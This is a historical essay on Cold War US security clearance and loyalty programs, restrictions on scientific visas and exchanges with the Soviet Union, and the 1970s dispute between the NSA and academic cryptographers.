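| 1947 | it had reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal |
| 1951 | it had a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty |
| 1953 | employing the person was not clearly consistent with national security |

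In 1947 an agency needed a positive reason to think someone disloyal before removing them, but from 1951 an unresolved doubt was enough. Eisenhower's order let agencies remove people whose loyalty nobody questioned, for reasons such as heavy drinking, mental illness or a risk of blackmail. It also listed "sexual perversion", which agencies used as grounds to dismiss gay men and lesbians. The order required agencies to reconsider old cases decided under a weaker standard, and it ended new appeals to the Loyalty Review Board.

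The change of standard affected John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine who advised the Public Health Service a few days a year and saw no secrets. In 1949 he answered a questionnaire about his associations, and his agency's board found no reasonable grounds to think him disloyal. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the Loyalty Review Board reopened his case in May 1951, just after the standard changed. The agency cleared him again, but the Review Board then held its own hearing, found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and barred him from federal employment. In 1955 the Court ruled that the board had exceeded its powers. The next year it ruled that the law behind Eisenhower's order covered only jobs that affected national security.

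### How a clearance case ran

Most atomic scientists worked for universities and companies under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, so they depended on a clearance rather than on the loyalty orders. A contractor could keep an employee who failed to get one, if it had other work to offer. The Commission's own employees lost their jobs. By late 1950 a case could go through these steps:

1. The FBI investigated the person and sent in a report.
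2. A local security office read the report and granted clearance if it contained nothing substantially derogatory.
3. Otherwise the file went to headquarters, which might order an informal interview to clear up the question.
4. If doubt remained, the person received a written statement of the reasons and could ask for a hearing before a local board, with a lawyer and witnesses.
5. The board made a recommendation to the local manager, who made one to the Commission's general manager. If the local manager was against clearance, the person could appeal to a review board in Washington.
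6. The general manager made the decision.

Until September 1950, only people already in the program could get a hearing. The Commission judged applicants on the investigators' report alone, with no appeal, so a young scientist looking for a first job had the least protection.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) reported that about 200,000 people had been through this process from January 1947 to the end of 1950. It reviewed about 2,300 of them further, just over 1 percent, and cleared about 700. The other 1,600 either were refused clearance or left before the Commission decided. The Commission did not separate these two groups, so the figure does not show how many it judged unfit.

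In the three years to mid-1953, the Commission's Santa Fe office, which oversaw Los Alamos, handled about 700 doubtful cases but held hearings in only 56. It had decided 46 of these, 28 in the person's favor and 18 against. The office also shrank the areas at Los Alamos that required a Q clearance and screened out unnecessary requests. It then processed 3,750 fewer Q clearances than in the previous year, without any reduction in the workforce.

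Companies with military contracts had a separate system, in which a favorable decision could later be reversed. Young describes the case of William Greene, an engineer who had risen from draftsman to general manager of his company. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearances because of alleged Communist friends and contacts with Soviet embassy officials. Greene answered that the friends were his former wife's and that he had gone to the embassy on business. The government called no witnesses and did not let him see the investigators' report. He won his appeal in January 1952, but the Secretary of the Navy overturned that decision the following year, and Greene lost his job. The Defense Department had to let people confront and question their accusers only after the Supreme Court ruled for Greene in 1959.

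### Edward Condon

Edward Condon's case shows that a security clearance gave scientists little protection against a determined critic in Congress. Condon, a theoretical physicist, directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He had left Los Alamos in 1943 after a few weeks, largely because he could not stand General Groves's compartmentalization. After the war he had campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy.

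On 1 March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The subcommittee had no evidence that he had given away a secret. It relied on his acquaintance with Soviet-bloc diplomats and suspected Communists. It quoted an FBI letter about his contacts with an alleged spy, but left out a sentence saying that no evidence connected those contacts with espionage.

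The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared Condon a few days earlier, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him again that July. Truman refused to give the House committee the file and ordered agencies not to release loyalty records to Congress. He later defended the policy as a way to protect informants, as well as employees facing "unfounded or disproved allegations".

In 1951 Condon left to run research at Corning Glass Works, where he needed a new clearance for military work. A Defense Department board granted it in July 1954. The Secretary of the Navy suspended it in October, so Condon gave up and resigned from the company. The government's own boards had repeatedly found in his favor, but another official could always reopen the question, and the government lost his services as a physicist.

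### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer, who had Communist relatives, friends and students, was one of the Army's calculated risks. Groves ordered his clearance in 1943 over security officers' objections. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed much the same record in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. Late in 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between him and secret data, and the Commission suspended his clearance that December. Its charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb program.

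A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June, with Henry Smyth, who had written the official report on the bomb project, dissenting. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) framed the question as whether the country's security "warrants" his continued access to Restricted Data, which in effect left him to justify that access. The majority cited "fundamental defects" of character, including lies to security officers, and associations that went beyond what was prudent.

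The most damaging lie concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told Oppenheimer during the war about a way of passing information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he was slow to report the approach and then gave security officers a false account. He told the board he had lied "because I was an idiot".

In December 2022 the Department of Energy vacated the decision against Oppenheimer because the Commission had broken its own rules. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, goes further and calls the hearing a sham that its organizers had prejudged. Nobody seriously thought Oppenheimer was a spy. His clearance was suspended, so he could not see the classified evidence against him. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, broke its rules and probably the law to get the result he wanted. But Wellerstein thinks a fair hearing would probably have ended the same way. Besides lying, Oppenheimer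 had carried on an affair with a former girlfriend who had Communist ties while he was running Los Alamos, which was very hard to excuse by the standards of 1954.

Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the Commission's reading of the law in 1954, although he did not regret having cleared him in 1943. Both judgments seem right. A rule that excluded a man with Oppenheimer's record would have protected the project from a risk that never materialized, but it would also have deprived the project of its director.

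The effect on scientific advice is harder to establish. Oppenheimer had chaired the Commission's main advisory committee until 1952. Vannevar Bush told the board that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. The commissioners said they had not relied on Oppenheimer's views about the hydrogen bomb, but other advisers could see that those views had been among the charges. Aftergood (2006) writes in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)* that the case sent "shock waves" through the scientific community. Wellerstein mentions an MIT student who tried to organize a protest and whose professors told him to keep his head down. These accounts show that scientists were alarmed, but nobody counted how many refused to advise the government or withheld unwelcome advice.

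### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 to study aeronautics. He helped found the rocket laboratory at Caltech that became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in 1945 the Army Air Forces sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance after the FBI accused him of having belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s, which he denied.

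Without a clearance, Qian could not do much of his research, and he decided to go back to China. Customs officials seized his papers and reported finding codes, which turned out to be tables of logarithms. Immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The immigration authorities then ordered him deported as a Communist, while other officials forbade him to leave because he knew too much about rockets. He spent five years confined to the Los Angeles area and shut out of secret work. In 1955, during talks with China in Geneva over prisoners and other citizens each country was holding, the United States let him go.

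China put him in charge of a new missile research academy in 1956 and tested a missile with a nuclear warhead ten years later. But the Soviet Union supplied missiles and engineers until 1960, and China had other scientists who had trained abroad, so it would very likely have built missiles without him, though perhaps later.

After the five-year delay, any secrets Qian remembered were less current, but he still had his know-how and his ability to organize research. Bush had overruled the Navy's objection to Arthur Compton in 1942 partly to avoid leaving an expert outside the government's control. Withdrawing Qian's access made sense if he was disloyal, but sending him to China made no sense either way, because it gave a rival a useful engineer.

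### Visas and passports

The Internal Security Act of 1950 and the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, both sponsored by Senator Pat McCarran, made it much harder for foreigners with suspected Communist ties to enter the country. In June 1952 Physics Today's *Science and Communication* summarized a report on the first act by a committee of the Federation of American Scientists. The committee knew of about 60 scientists whose visas the State Department had refused or delayed indefinitely, and guessed the true number was at least three times higher. It thought at least half of the foreign scientists who wanted to come had some difficulty. Those who got visas usually waited from four months to more than a year, but invitations to meetings seldom went out more than six months ahead.

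French scientists had the most trouble. About 70 percent of them were or had been members of the Association des Travailleurs Scientifiques, and consulates refused visas to almost everyone connected with it. The committee said that the association had members of every political color, and suspected that the refusals were because of Frédéric Joliot, who had turned down Szilard's appeal for secrecy in 1939 and had been president of the association for one year after the war. Joliot was by then a Communist, but the rule mostly kept out other scientists.

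These figures came from scientists campaigning against the policy, who heard mainly from people with complaints. Later that year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described 26 cases, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Leading U.S. Scientists Assail McCarran Immigration Act*. In the same issue the sociologist Edward Shils called the excluded Europeans "almost all of them anti-Communist" (quoted in TIME's *McCarran Curtain*). But a count of refusals can also understate the harm. The physicist Victor Weisskopf later reported that refusals had fallen because many scientists no longer bothered to apply (TIME's *Dry Stream*). In 1953 an international congress of geneticists, with the United States in mind, asked that its next meeting not be held in any country likely to bar scientists for their politics.

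American laboratories probably lost know-how as a result, because a visitor might be the only person who could explain a technique, as the Federation's committee pointed out. The Harvard physicist John Van Vleck went much further, telling a meeting in 1953 that the country would not have developed the atomic bomb or radar if these rules had applied in 1942 (Uilman, *McCarran Act Hits Science, Van Vleck Tells Physicists*). His claim is hard to believe as stated, because most of the refugee physicists had arrived before 1942. His colleague Norman Ramsey argued more carefully, in The Harvard Crimson's *Ramsey Labels 1952 McCarran Act Harmful*, that many leading physicists had immigrated outside the national quotas, under a provision for professors that the 1952 act removed.

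The State Department also stopped some Americans from traveling abroad. *A Culture of Secrecy* notes that members of organizations on the Attorney General's list could be denied passports. In 1952 the department refused one to Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist who wanted to attend a meeting on proteins in London. He got a passport a few months later and visited England that summer, but did not go to see the X-ray photographs of DNA that had been made in London. This is evidence against the popular story that the refusal cost him the discovery of DNA's structure by keeping him from seeing the photographs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Congress had not authorized the department to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations.

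### Did the programs catch spies?

The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* estimates that the government screened more than five million people between 1947 and 1956. About 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned, together about 0.3 percent of those screened. The Civil Service Commission counted 8,008 "security risks" who had left federal employment under Eisenhower's program, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty (Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*).

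There is little sign that any of them were spies. Seth Richardson, the chairman of the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the program had not uncovered a single case of espionage. Codebreakers exposed Fuchs, a defector exposed May, and the confessions that followed Fuchs's arrest led to Greenglass. The programs also came too late to prevent the worst losses, since the known spies at Los Alamos had left by the end of 1946.

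The better argument for the programs is that they could have kept such people out to begin with. Shils wrote in 1956 that the system was based on the assumption that spies came from among people who sympathized with the Soviet Union, were open to blackmail, or were prone to careless talk. Most of the atomic spies had spied out of political conviction, so looking for Communists was not foolish. A thorough check would probably have stopped Greenglass, who had belonged to the Young Communist League, but it might still have missed Fuchs, as the British checks had.

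Spies were so rare that even a check that caught them could exclude far more people who weren't spies. About 200,000 people worked on the wartime atomic projects, and at least five of them spied. The Atomic Energy Commission later investigated about the same number and lost or refused 1,600. If a wartime check had turned away that many people, including the five known spies, it would have excluded about 320 others for each spy. That trade-off might have been worth it at Los Alamos, where one spy could do enormous damage. It is much harder to justify for Peters, who saw no secrets.

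The programs may also have deterred people from spying, or led Soviet officers to stop recruiting American Communists. *A Culture of Secrecy* finds no clear sign that Soviet espionage achieved anything significant after Los Alamos. Deterrence could explain some of this, but so could the defections and arrests that had broken up the Soviet networks. The lull ended in the late 1960s, when John Walker, a Navy communications specialist with a clearance, began selling the Soviets the keys to American military codes. He did it for money, so a search for Communist associations would not have found him.

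## US–Soviet scientific exchanges

In the 1950s the McCarran acts kept many scientists from friendly countries out of the United States, yet by the end of the decade the government was inviting scientists from the Soviet Union. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) traces the idea of exchanges to a 1955 meeting in Geneva, where Soviet and Western leaders discussed increasing contacts. In January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed an exchange agreement, usually called the Lacy–Zarubin agreement after the officials who negotiated it. It covered education, culture and information as well as science. At the Soviets' suggestion, it also provided for a separate program between the two national academies of science, which the academies agreed on in 1959.

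Moscow mainly wanted technology from the exchanges, while Washington wanted to bring American culture and information to Soviet citizens and often held up technical exchanges until Moscow accepted cultural ones. Washington also hoped that Soviet visitors would go home impressed. The American public was wary of scientific exchanges. The history *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* cites a 1963 Harris poll in which 69 percent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent favored exchanging scientists and engineers.

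### How the exchanges worked

The academies counted visits in person-months (one person staying for one month), and each side sent about as many as it received. Visits lasted up to several weeks at first, but by the late 1960s stays of up to a year were common. In the mid-1970s the program reached 167 person-months a year in each direction, equivalent to about 14 visitors in each country at any one time. It fell to 50 in the early 1980s because of budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the program.

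Scientists applied to their own academy, and the host government then decided whether to admit them. An American laboratory could ask for a particular Soviet scientist, but Moscow did not have to send that person. Philip Handler, the president of the American academy, told Congress in 1978 that hosts heard "with monotonous regularity" that the scientist they had invited could not come, and were then asked to accept someone else. *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (Phillips, 1986), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had to certify each traveler as politically reliable. The best person in a field might fail this test or know state secrets. Soviet officials also had their own list of subjects they wanted to learn about.

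A separate program for students and university scholars exchanged 1,742 Americans and 1,770 Soviets between 1958 and 1983. A quota kept the numbers almost equal, but it did not balance what the two sides learned. The typical American was a young specialist in Soviet history, politics or languages, while the Soviet Union sent mainly scientists and engineers in their thirties and early forties.

In the early 1970s Henry Kissinger made scientific cooperation a centerpiece of détente, the attempt to improve relations with Moscow. By the National Research Council's count, the two governments signed 11 agreements on science and technology, covering subjects such as space, medicine, agriculture, the oceans, atomic energy and the artificial heart. By the late 1970s these agreements brought nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year, far more than the academies' program did. According to Phillips, the American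 agencies that ran them had no special experience with the Soviets and did not always insist on full details of the nominees in time for a security review.

The agreements produced some useful work. A Congressional Research Service (1977) review of the oceans agreement found that Americans had started most of the projects and that the agreement had made it much easier for Soviet scientists to join POLYMODE, a large study of ocean eddies.

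### Fusion research and the tokamak

The clearest example of mutual gain comes from research on fusion power. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. To use it in a power station, physicists have to keep a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei, away from the container walls. One way is to hold the plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The field lines have to twist as they go around, because in a simple ring the particles drift into the wall.

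American and Soviet physicists first worked on controlled fusion in secret. In the Soviet Union, Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov began formulating the principles of magnetic confinement in 1950, according to Smirnov (2009), *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*. The Soviet design, the tokamak, twists the magnetic field by driving a strong electric current through the plasma. At Princeton, Lyman Spitzer designed the stellarator, which twists the field through the shape of the chamber or with extra coils outside it. According to Stix (1998), *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*, Spitzer had also thought of the tokamak's method by January 1952, but dropped it because the current could not run steadily and would probably disturb the plasma. Secrecy complicated work even within Spitzer's two-man team. While the mathematician Martin Kruskal waited for his clearance, Spitzer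 gave him a central problem to solve without telling him what it was for.

The United States and Britain declassified their fusion research in 1958, in time for the second Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Physicists on both sides could now compare results. Princeton's largest stellarator, which started up in 1961, was disappointing. Its plasma usually followed a rule called Bohm scaling:

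confinement time ∝ magnetic field strength ÷ electron temperature

The rule meant that plasma escaped faster as it got hotter, which was a problem for anyone trying to build a reactor.

In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk in Siberia, Lev Artsimovich announced that his group's T-3 tokamak had heated electrons to more than 10 million degrees and held the plasma for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's stellarator had never passed one million degrees or one millisecond. Melvin Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that the results were impossible, according to *August 1968*, a history by the international fusion project ITER. He thought the Soviets had measured "runaway" electrons, a small number of very fast ones that can make a plasma look hotter than it is.

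Artsimovich invited a British team to Moscow to check. Scientists at Britain's Culham laboratory had developed a way to measure temperature with a laser. Electrons in the plasma scatter the laser light, and their motion changes its wavelength, so the spread of wavelengths shows how fast most of the electrons are moving. A few runaway electrons would not distort the result much. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* reports that the team brought five tonnes of equipment and had to open up the tokamak to fit windows for the beam. By early August 1969 they had measured 88 plasma shots, most of them at around 10 million degrees.

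The team published its results that November in *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). The results agreed with the earlier measurements wherever the two could be compared directly. Valery Chuyanov, a Soviet physicist who went to Culham in exchange for the British team, remembered the true figures as almost twice as good as Artsimovich had claimed, but the paper supports only agreement with the earlier measurements.

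Princeton converted its stellarator to a tokamak in 1969. The Americans had begun to change their minds about tokamaks before the British measurements, although ITER presents the conversion as an immediate response to them. Artsimovich had visited the United States that spring, based at MIT. In an interview with Gloria Lubkin, he argued that the stellarator's poor performance was no reason to treat Bohm scaling as a law of nature. By July, according to Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969), his visit had prompted many tokamak proposals, including ones from Princeton, Oak Ridge and MIT. The British measurements probably settled the remaining doubts.

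Soviet physicists had presented preliminary tokamak results in 1965, but publication alone persuaded few people in the West. It took months of personal contact, and a foreign team with its own instruments, to convince the rest. The Soviets gained independent confirmation and experience with the laser method, while the Americans gained a better machine. It is unclear how much time the exchange saved, because Princeton had already run a device in 1956 that Stix calls America's first tokamak, and someone might have returned to the idea without it.

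This was also an unusually easy case. The research was civilian and no longer secret, the Soviets were ahead, and the team that went to Moscow was British. It shows that exchanges could be very valuable to the West, but not that they typically were.

### Who benefited

The Twentieth Century Fund's *Raised Curtain* (1976) noted that nobody had made a thorough independent appraisal of the exchanges in almost twenty years. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had suggested in 1975 that the exchange of know-how "may favor the Soviet Union", but it thought political considerations might justify the imbalance.

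An American academy panel led by Carl Kaysen produced the best-known review in December 1977. It surveyed more than 100 Americans who had taken part in the academies' exchange program. The panel found substantial scientific benefits to the United States but valued the less tangible benefits more: American scientists could follow their Soviet colleagues' work, bring them into the international scientific community, and raise human rights cases. The panel admitted that Americans had probably taught more than they learned, though it expected the balance to become more equal. It was not especially worried about leaks, because the program focused on basic research.

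The Kaysen panel's conclusions are believable but not independent. The academy was reviewing its own program, and people who enjoyed a research trip are likely to say it was worthwhile. The admission that Americans taught more than they learned is more convincing because it goes against that bias.

The Kaysen report was one of more than 25 American evaluations in the 1970s and early 1980s. The National Research Council, part of the academies, describes their conclusions as broadly consistent. The most successful projects had specific goals and involved fields in which the two countries were about equally strong. Leaks of militarily sensitive information were minimal, largely because the two countries had cooperated little in areas of military importance. This is good evidence that the existing exchanges were fairly safe, but not that exchanges in more sensitive fields would have been.

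A 1985 White House comparison helps explain why the Americans taught more. It rated the Soviet Union as comparable to the United States in mathematics and in theoretical work in several branches of physics, but weaker in computer science, molecular biology and most of the experimental fields it listed. Experimental skill is largely know-how, so Soviet visitors to American laboratories often had more to learn that they could not get from publications.

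### The critics' case and the reply

Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in January 1982 that the exchanges had mostly "not been reciprocal" and that the Soviets exploited them to gather technical information for their military. Phillips gives three examples:

- Sergei Gubin studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan in 1976–1977, under a professor who advised the Navy on them. He went on working on fuel-air weapons after he returned home.
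- Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy, from a shipbuilding institute in Leningrad, studied very low-flying aircraft at Michigan in 1979–1980. The Soviet military had been interested in such craft for some time.
- Talis Bachman, a psychologist, studied how people interact with machines at Vanderbilt University in 1980–1981, and attended a demonstration of work that the Pentagon had funded.

Gubin's case is the most worrying, because he came from an institute known for training weapons researchers and continued the same work afterwards. Bachman's case is much weaker, because although Phillips connects Bachman's subject to cockpit displays, almost any research on perception might be useful to a pilot. All three visitors apparently studied what American officials had allowed them to study, so the screening was at least partly at fault.

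Other visitors broke the rules. They worked outside their agreed field, spent long hours collecting unrelated material in the library, or tried to evade travel limits. In one or two cases they did something clearly illegal. The Corson panel found that none of this had produced an identifiable military benefit. In 1985, however, the government published a list of information that it said the Soviets had obtained through scientific exchanges, including methods of making composite materials for missiles and acoustic data for submarine-detecting sonar. Phillips thought the list was probably based on French intelligence. If it is accurate, the exchanges leaked more than their defenders had believed, though it does not show what the Soviet military did with the information.

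The critics also complained that Americans got less in return. Soviet officials were reluctant to let American scientists into some of the best research centers, and a 1983 law on workplace secrets made it dangerous for Soviet scientists to discuss unpublished work without permission. Even before that, Soviet travelers had instructions to talk only about what the Soviet press had already published.

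Defenders of the exchanges answered that most of the American work was already in print, while much Soviet research was unknown in the West. Hosts made this argument when the government refused visas to their visitors, but with little success. The first point does not address know-how, the critics' main concern. The second is stronger, because Soviet secrecy made a visit more valuable to the Americans too. Even a guarded visitor could tell them who was doing good work and which problems Soviet scientists considered important.

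Some of the people most worried about leaks still wanted exchanges. Admiral Inman said in 1983 that exchanges supplied American intelligence and diplomacy with specialists who knew Soviet society firsthand. Phillips wanted each program reviewed more strictly, and Soviet scientists admitted only in proportion to the number of American specialists on Soviet politics who could work freely in the Soviet Union. There was some evidence that such bargaining worked, since Moscow accepted more American students of contemporary Soviet affairs once the State Department became more selective about visas.

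### The Umnov dispute

In January 1982, the government had difficulty when it tried to control a visit more closely. Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet specialist in walking robots, planned to spend three months at Stanford, Wisconsin, Auburn and Ohio State under the academies' program. The State Department said he could see only published material. It limited him to the mechanical theory of how robots move, and barred him from industrial sites, control units and programming techniques. The American academy sent the universities these conditions by letter.

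Stanford refused to enforce the State Department's restrictions on Umnov, a Soviet visitor, as the Associated Press reported in *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982). Thousands of scholars visited its campus each year with free access to its programs. The university said it could not police a visitor and that trying would disrupt research. Bernard Roth, Umnov's intended host, called the restrictions "absurd" and said Americans in the field had learned from the Russians. Wisconsin also planned to withdraw. A professor at Ohio State was willing to enforce the conditions for two or three days, but not for the six weeks Umnov was supposed to spend there.

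Some of Stanford's robotics researchers disagreed with the university. They thought their field had military uses and did not want Umnov in their laboratory. They believed personal contact and unpublished reports would help Soviet researchers sooner than journals would, even if all the work was eventually published.

In February the State Department proposed easier terms, according to Senger's *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist*. Umnov could see any research intended for open publication or for presentation at lectures and seminars, but he still could not visit companies. Stanford accepted these terms because it could treat him like any other foreign visitor. The new rule was practical because it depended on the kind of research rather than on whether a result had already been published, and nobody had to follow Umnov around campus.

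The compromise was never put into practice. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reported that the State Department then refused him a visa. Physics Today's *How will revisions to export regulations affect research?* mentions similar restrictions on foreign students and scholars at MIT, Minnesota and Iowa. The government also placed conditions on a proposed MIT visit by Mikhail Gololobov, a Soviet scientist interested in biology and nutrition.

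### Suspensions over Afghanistan and Sakharov

Politics had interrupted the exchanges before. The Americans caused most of the interruptions around 1980, but in the summer of 1960 the Soviets expelled two American exchange participants and postponed the visits of others while they were trying the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and exiled Sakharov, by then its best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky the following month. Within weeks, the Carter administration kept Soviet-bloc scientists out of two conferences in California, one on computer memory and the other on lasers and fusion. It also let the general exchange agreement expire. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan let the agreements on science and technology, space, and energy lapse. American research also suffered. Ackland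 and Atlas report that the refusal to renew the agreement put at risk a planned Soviet shipment of about $1 million worth of equipment to Fermilab, near Chicago, for a joint physics experiment.

The American academy responded separately to Sakharov's exile. In February 1980 its council suspended joint symposia, workshops and new projects for six months, and it later extended the suspension until 1985. The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and these continued. This is the National Research Council's account, which is more specific than Phillips's statement that the academy canceled its exchange program.

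The suspension made the academy's disapproval clear, but there is little sign that it helped Sakharov. By 1985 the council had concluded that its contacts with the Soviet academy were too weak to give it a realistic hope of influencing human rights cases. It restored the full program while Sakharov was still in exile. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed him to return to Moscow in December 1986, during a wider relaxation that had many other causes.

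### Pugwash and arms control

Scientists also met to discuss nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village that hosted the first one in 1957. Although the Soviets needed official permission to travel, participants attended as individuals rather than as government delegates, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments to them.

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The stations would reduce the need for foreign inspectors, whom Moscow regarded as potential spies. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in his letters to President Kennedy that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections they would still need, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal.

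Americans also used Pugwash and related meetings in the 1960s to argue that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defenses by treaty in 1972. The discussions probably helped some Soviet scientists understand the argument, but Soviet leaders also had financial and military reasons to want limits, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed to the treaty.

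The two academies started their own arms-control talks when official relations were at their worst. Specialists held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and the first regular one in January 1982, and had met 30 times by 2004. The American academy thought the talks so important that it exempted them from the suspension over Sakharov. The talks were closed to the public, which let participants speak more frankly but makes their influence on either government hard to trace.

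## The dispute over public cryptography research

The State Department could refuse a visa to a Soviet visitor such as Nikolay Umnov, but it had no similar power over Americans who studied cryptography at American universities. This hardly mattered while the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors did nearly all the serious work in the field. In the mid-1970s, however, a few academics who had no clearances or secret information began to publish methods that the agency regarded as classified.

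### What public-key cryptography made possible

Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages needed to share a secret key, the number or setting used to scramble and unscramble them. They had to deliver the key safely beforehand, for example by courier. Armies and embassies could do this, but it was impractical for a bank that wanted to deal by computer with thousands of strangers.

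In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around the problem. In a public-key system, each person has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The House Committee on Government Operations printed a comparison to a mailbox whose lock has two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for putting letters in and keeps secret the one for taking them out.

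Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised the best-known version, called RSA, in 1977. With unrealistically small numbers, it works like this:

1. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and keeps them secret. The receiver publishes their product, 22, and a second number, 3.
2. The sender turns the message into a number, say 4, and raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64. The sender divides by 22 and transmits the remainder, 20.
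3. The receiver raises 20 to the power of 7, divides by 22, and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

The private key is 7. Anyone who knows that 22 is 2 times 11 can calculate it, so a real system uses very large primes. Multiplying them is easy, but recovering them from their product would take an ordinary computer far too long.

The inventors of RSA offered a technical report on it to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed several people involved in the dispute, reports that the inventors received 7,000 requests.

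### Why the NSA objected

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that the NSA feared publication would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, or to discover that their existing codes were weak. It also feared that publication might reveal principles that American code machines relied on. These machines stayed in use for decades. Some in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

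Admiral Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that the academics had not yet published anything the government did not already know. His staff were more worried about what the academics might discover in the next ten years. He also said that the country had already lost intelligence because of publication, and that the House intelligence committee had seen the evidence. He could not describe that evidence in public, so outsiders could not judge it.

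Hellman replied that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment and that they were catching up. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, had estimated that the NSA could read only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. Hellman thought the United States, as the most computerized country, had the most to lose from weak codes. His argument about computers was strong, but Kahn's figure was an outsider's estimate, and the readable 4 percent might have included some of the most valuable messages.

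### The Meyer letter and the Cornell symposium

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that articles on cryptography might break the arms export regulations, and that the institute and its authors could face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. He had written the letter on Inman's first day as the agency's director, and the Senate intelligence committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

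Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University on 10 October. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded three days before the symposium began that publishing was legal. Schwartz thought the government could plausibly invoke only the arms export law, and that a prosecution might fail on First Amendment grounds. Hellman remembers Schwartz also saying that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him.

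Schwartz advised against letting the students, Merkle and Pohlig, speak. He warned that Stanford might have trouble justifying paying their legal bills because they were not employees, and that a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to go ahead at first but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

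The research came out despite Meyer's letter, but the letter showed how a vague law can frighten people even if nobody enforces it. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms regulations were unconstitutional as a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private researchers. They thought a review requirement with precise guidelines and proper safeguards might be acceptable. The researchers did not see this opinion until a House subcommittee made it public in February 1980. Inman said his own lawyers and the Defense Department's disagreed with it.

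The State Department tried to clarify the rules that same month. It said that researchers could publish cryptographic data in the United States without approval but needed it to disclose the data to foreigners in a lecture or an informal conversation. A researcher might therefore need a license to explain a new method to a foreign colleague before an American journal published it.

### The Davida and Seattle secrecy orders

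The government had clearer powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation applied for a patent on a device that George Davida, of the Milwaukee campus, had invented to protect computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, had supported his work. In April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. He faced prison and a fine if he disclosed the invention, but the order included no explanation of why disclosure would be dangerous or how he could appeal.

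Davida first heard about the order by telephone, while students waiting in his office couldn't help overhearing. His department had been sending his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had also put some of the material in a grant proposal. He now had to name the people he had sent it to, which would draw them into the case. He worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

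At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle planned to sell to the public. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Both cases attracted wide press coverage, and the Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and the scrambler order in October.

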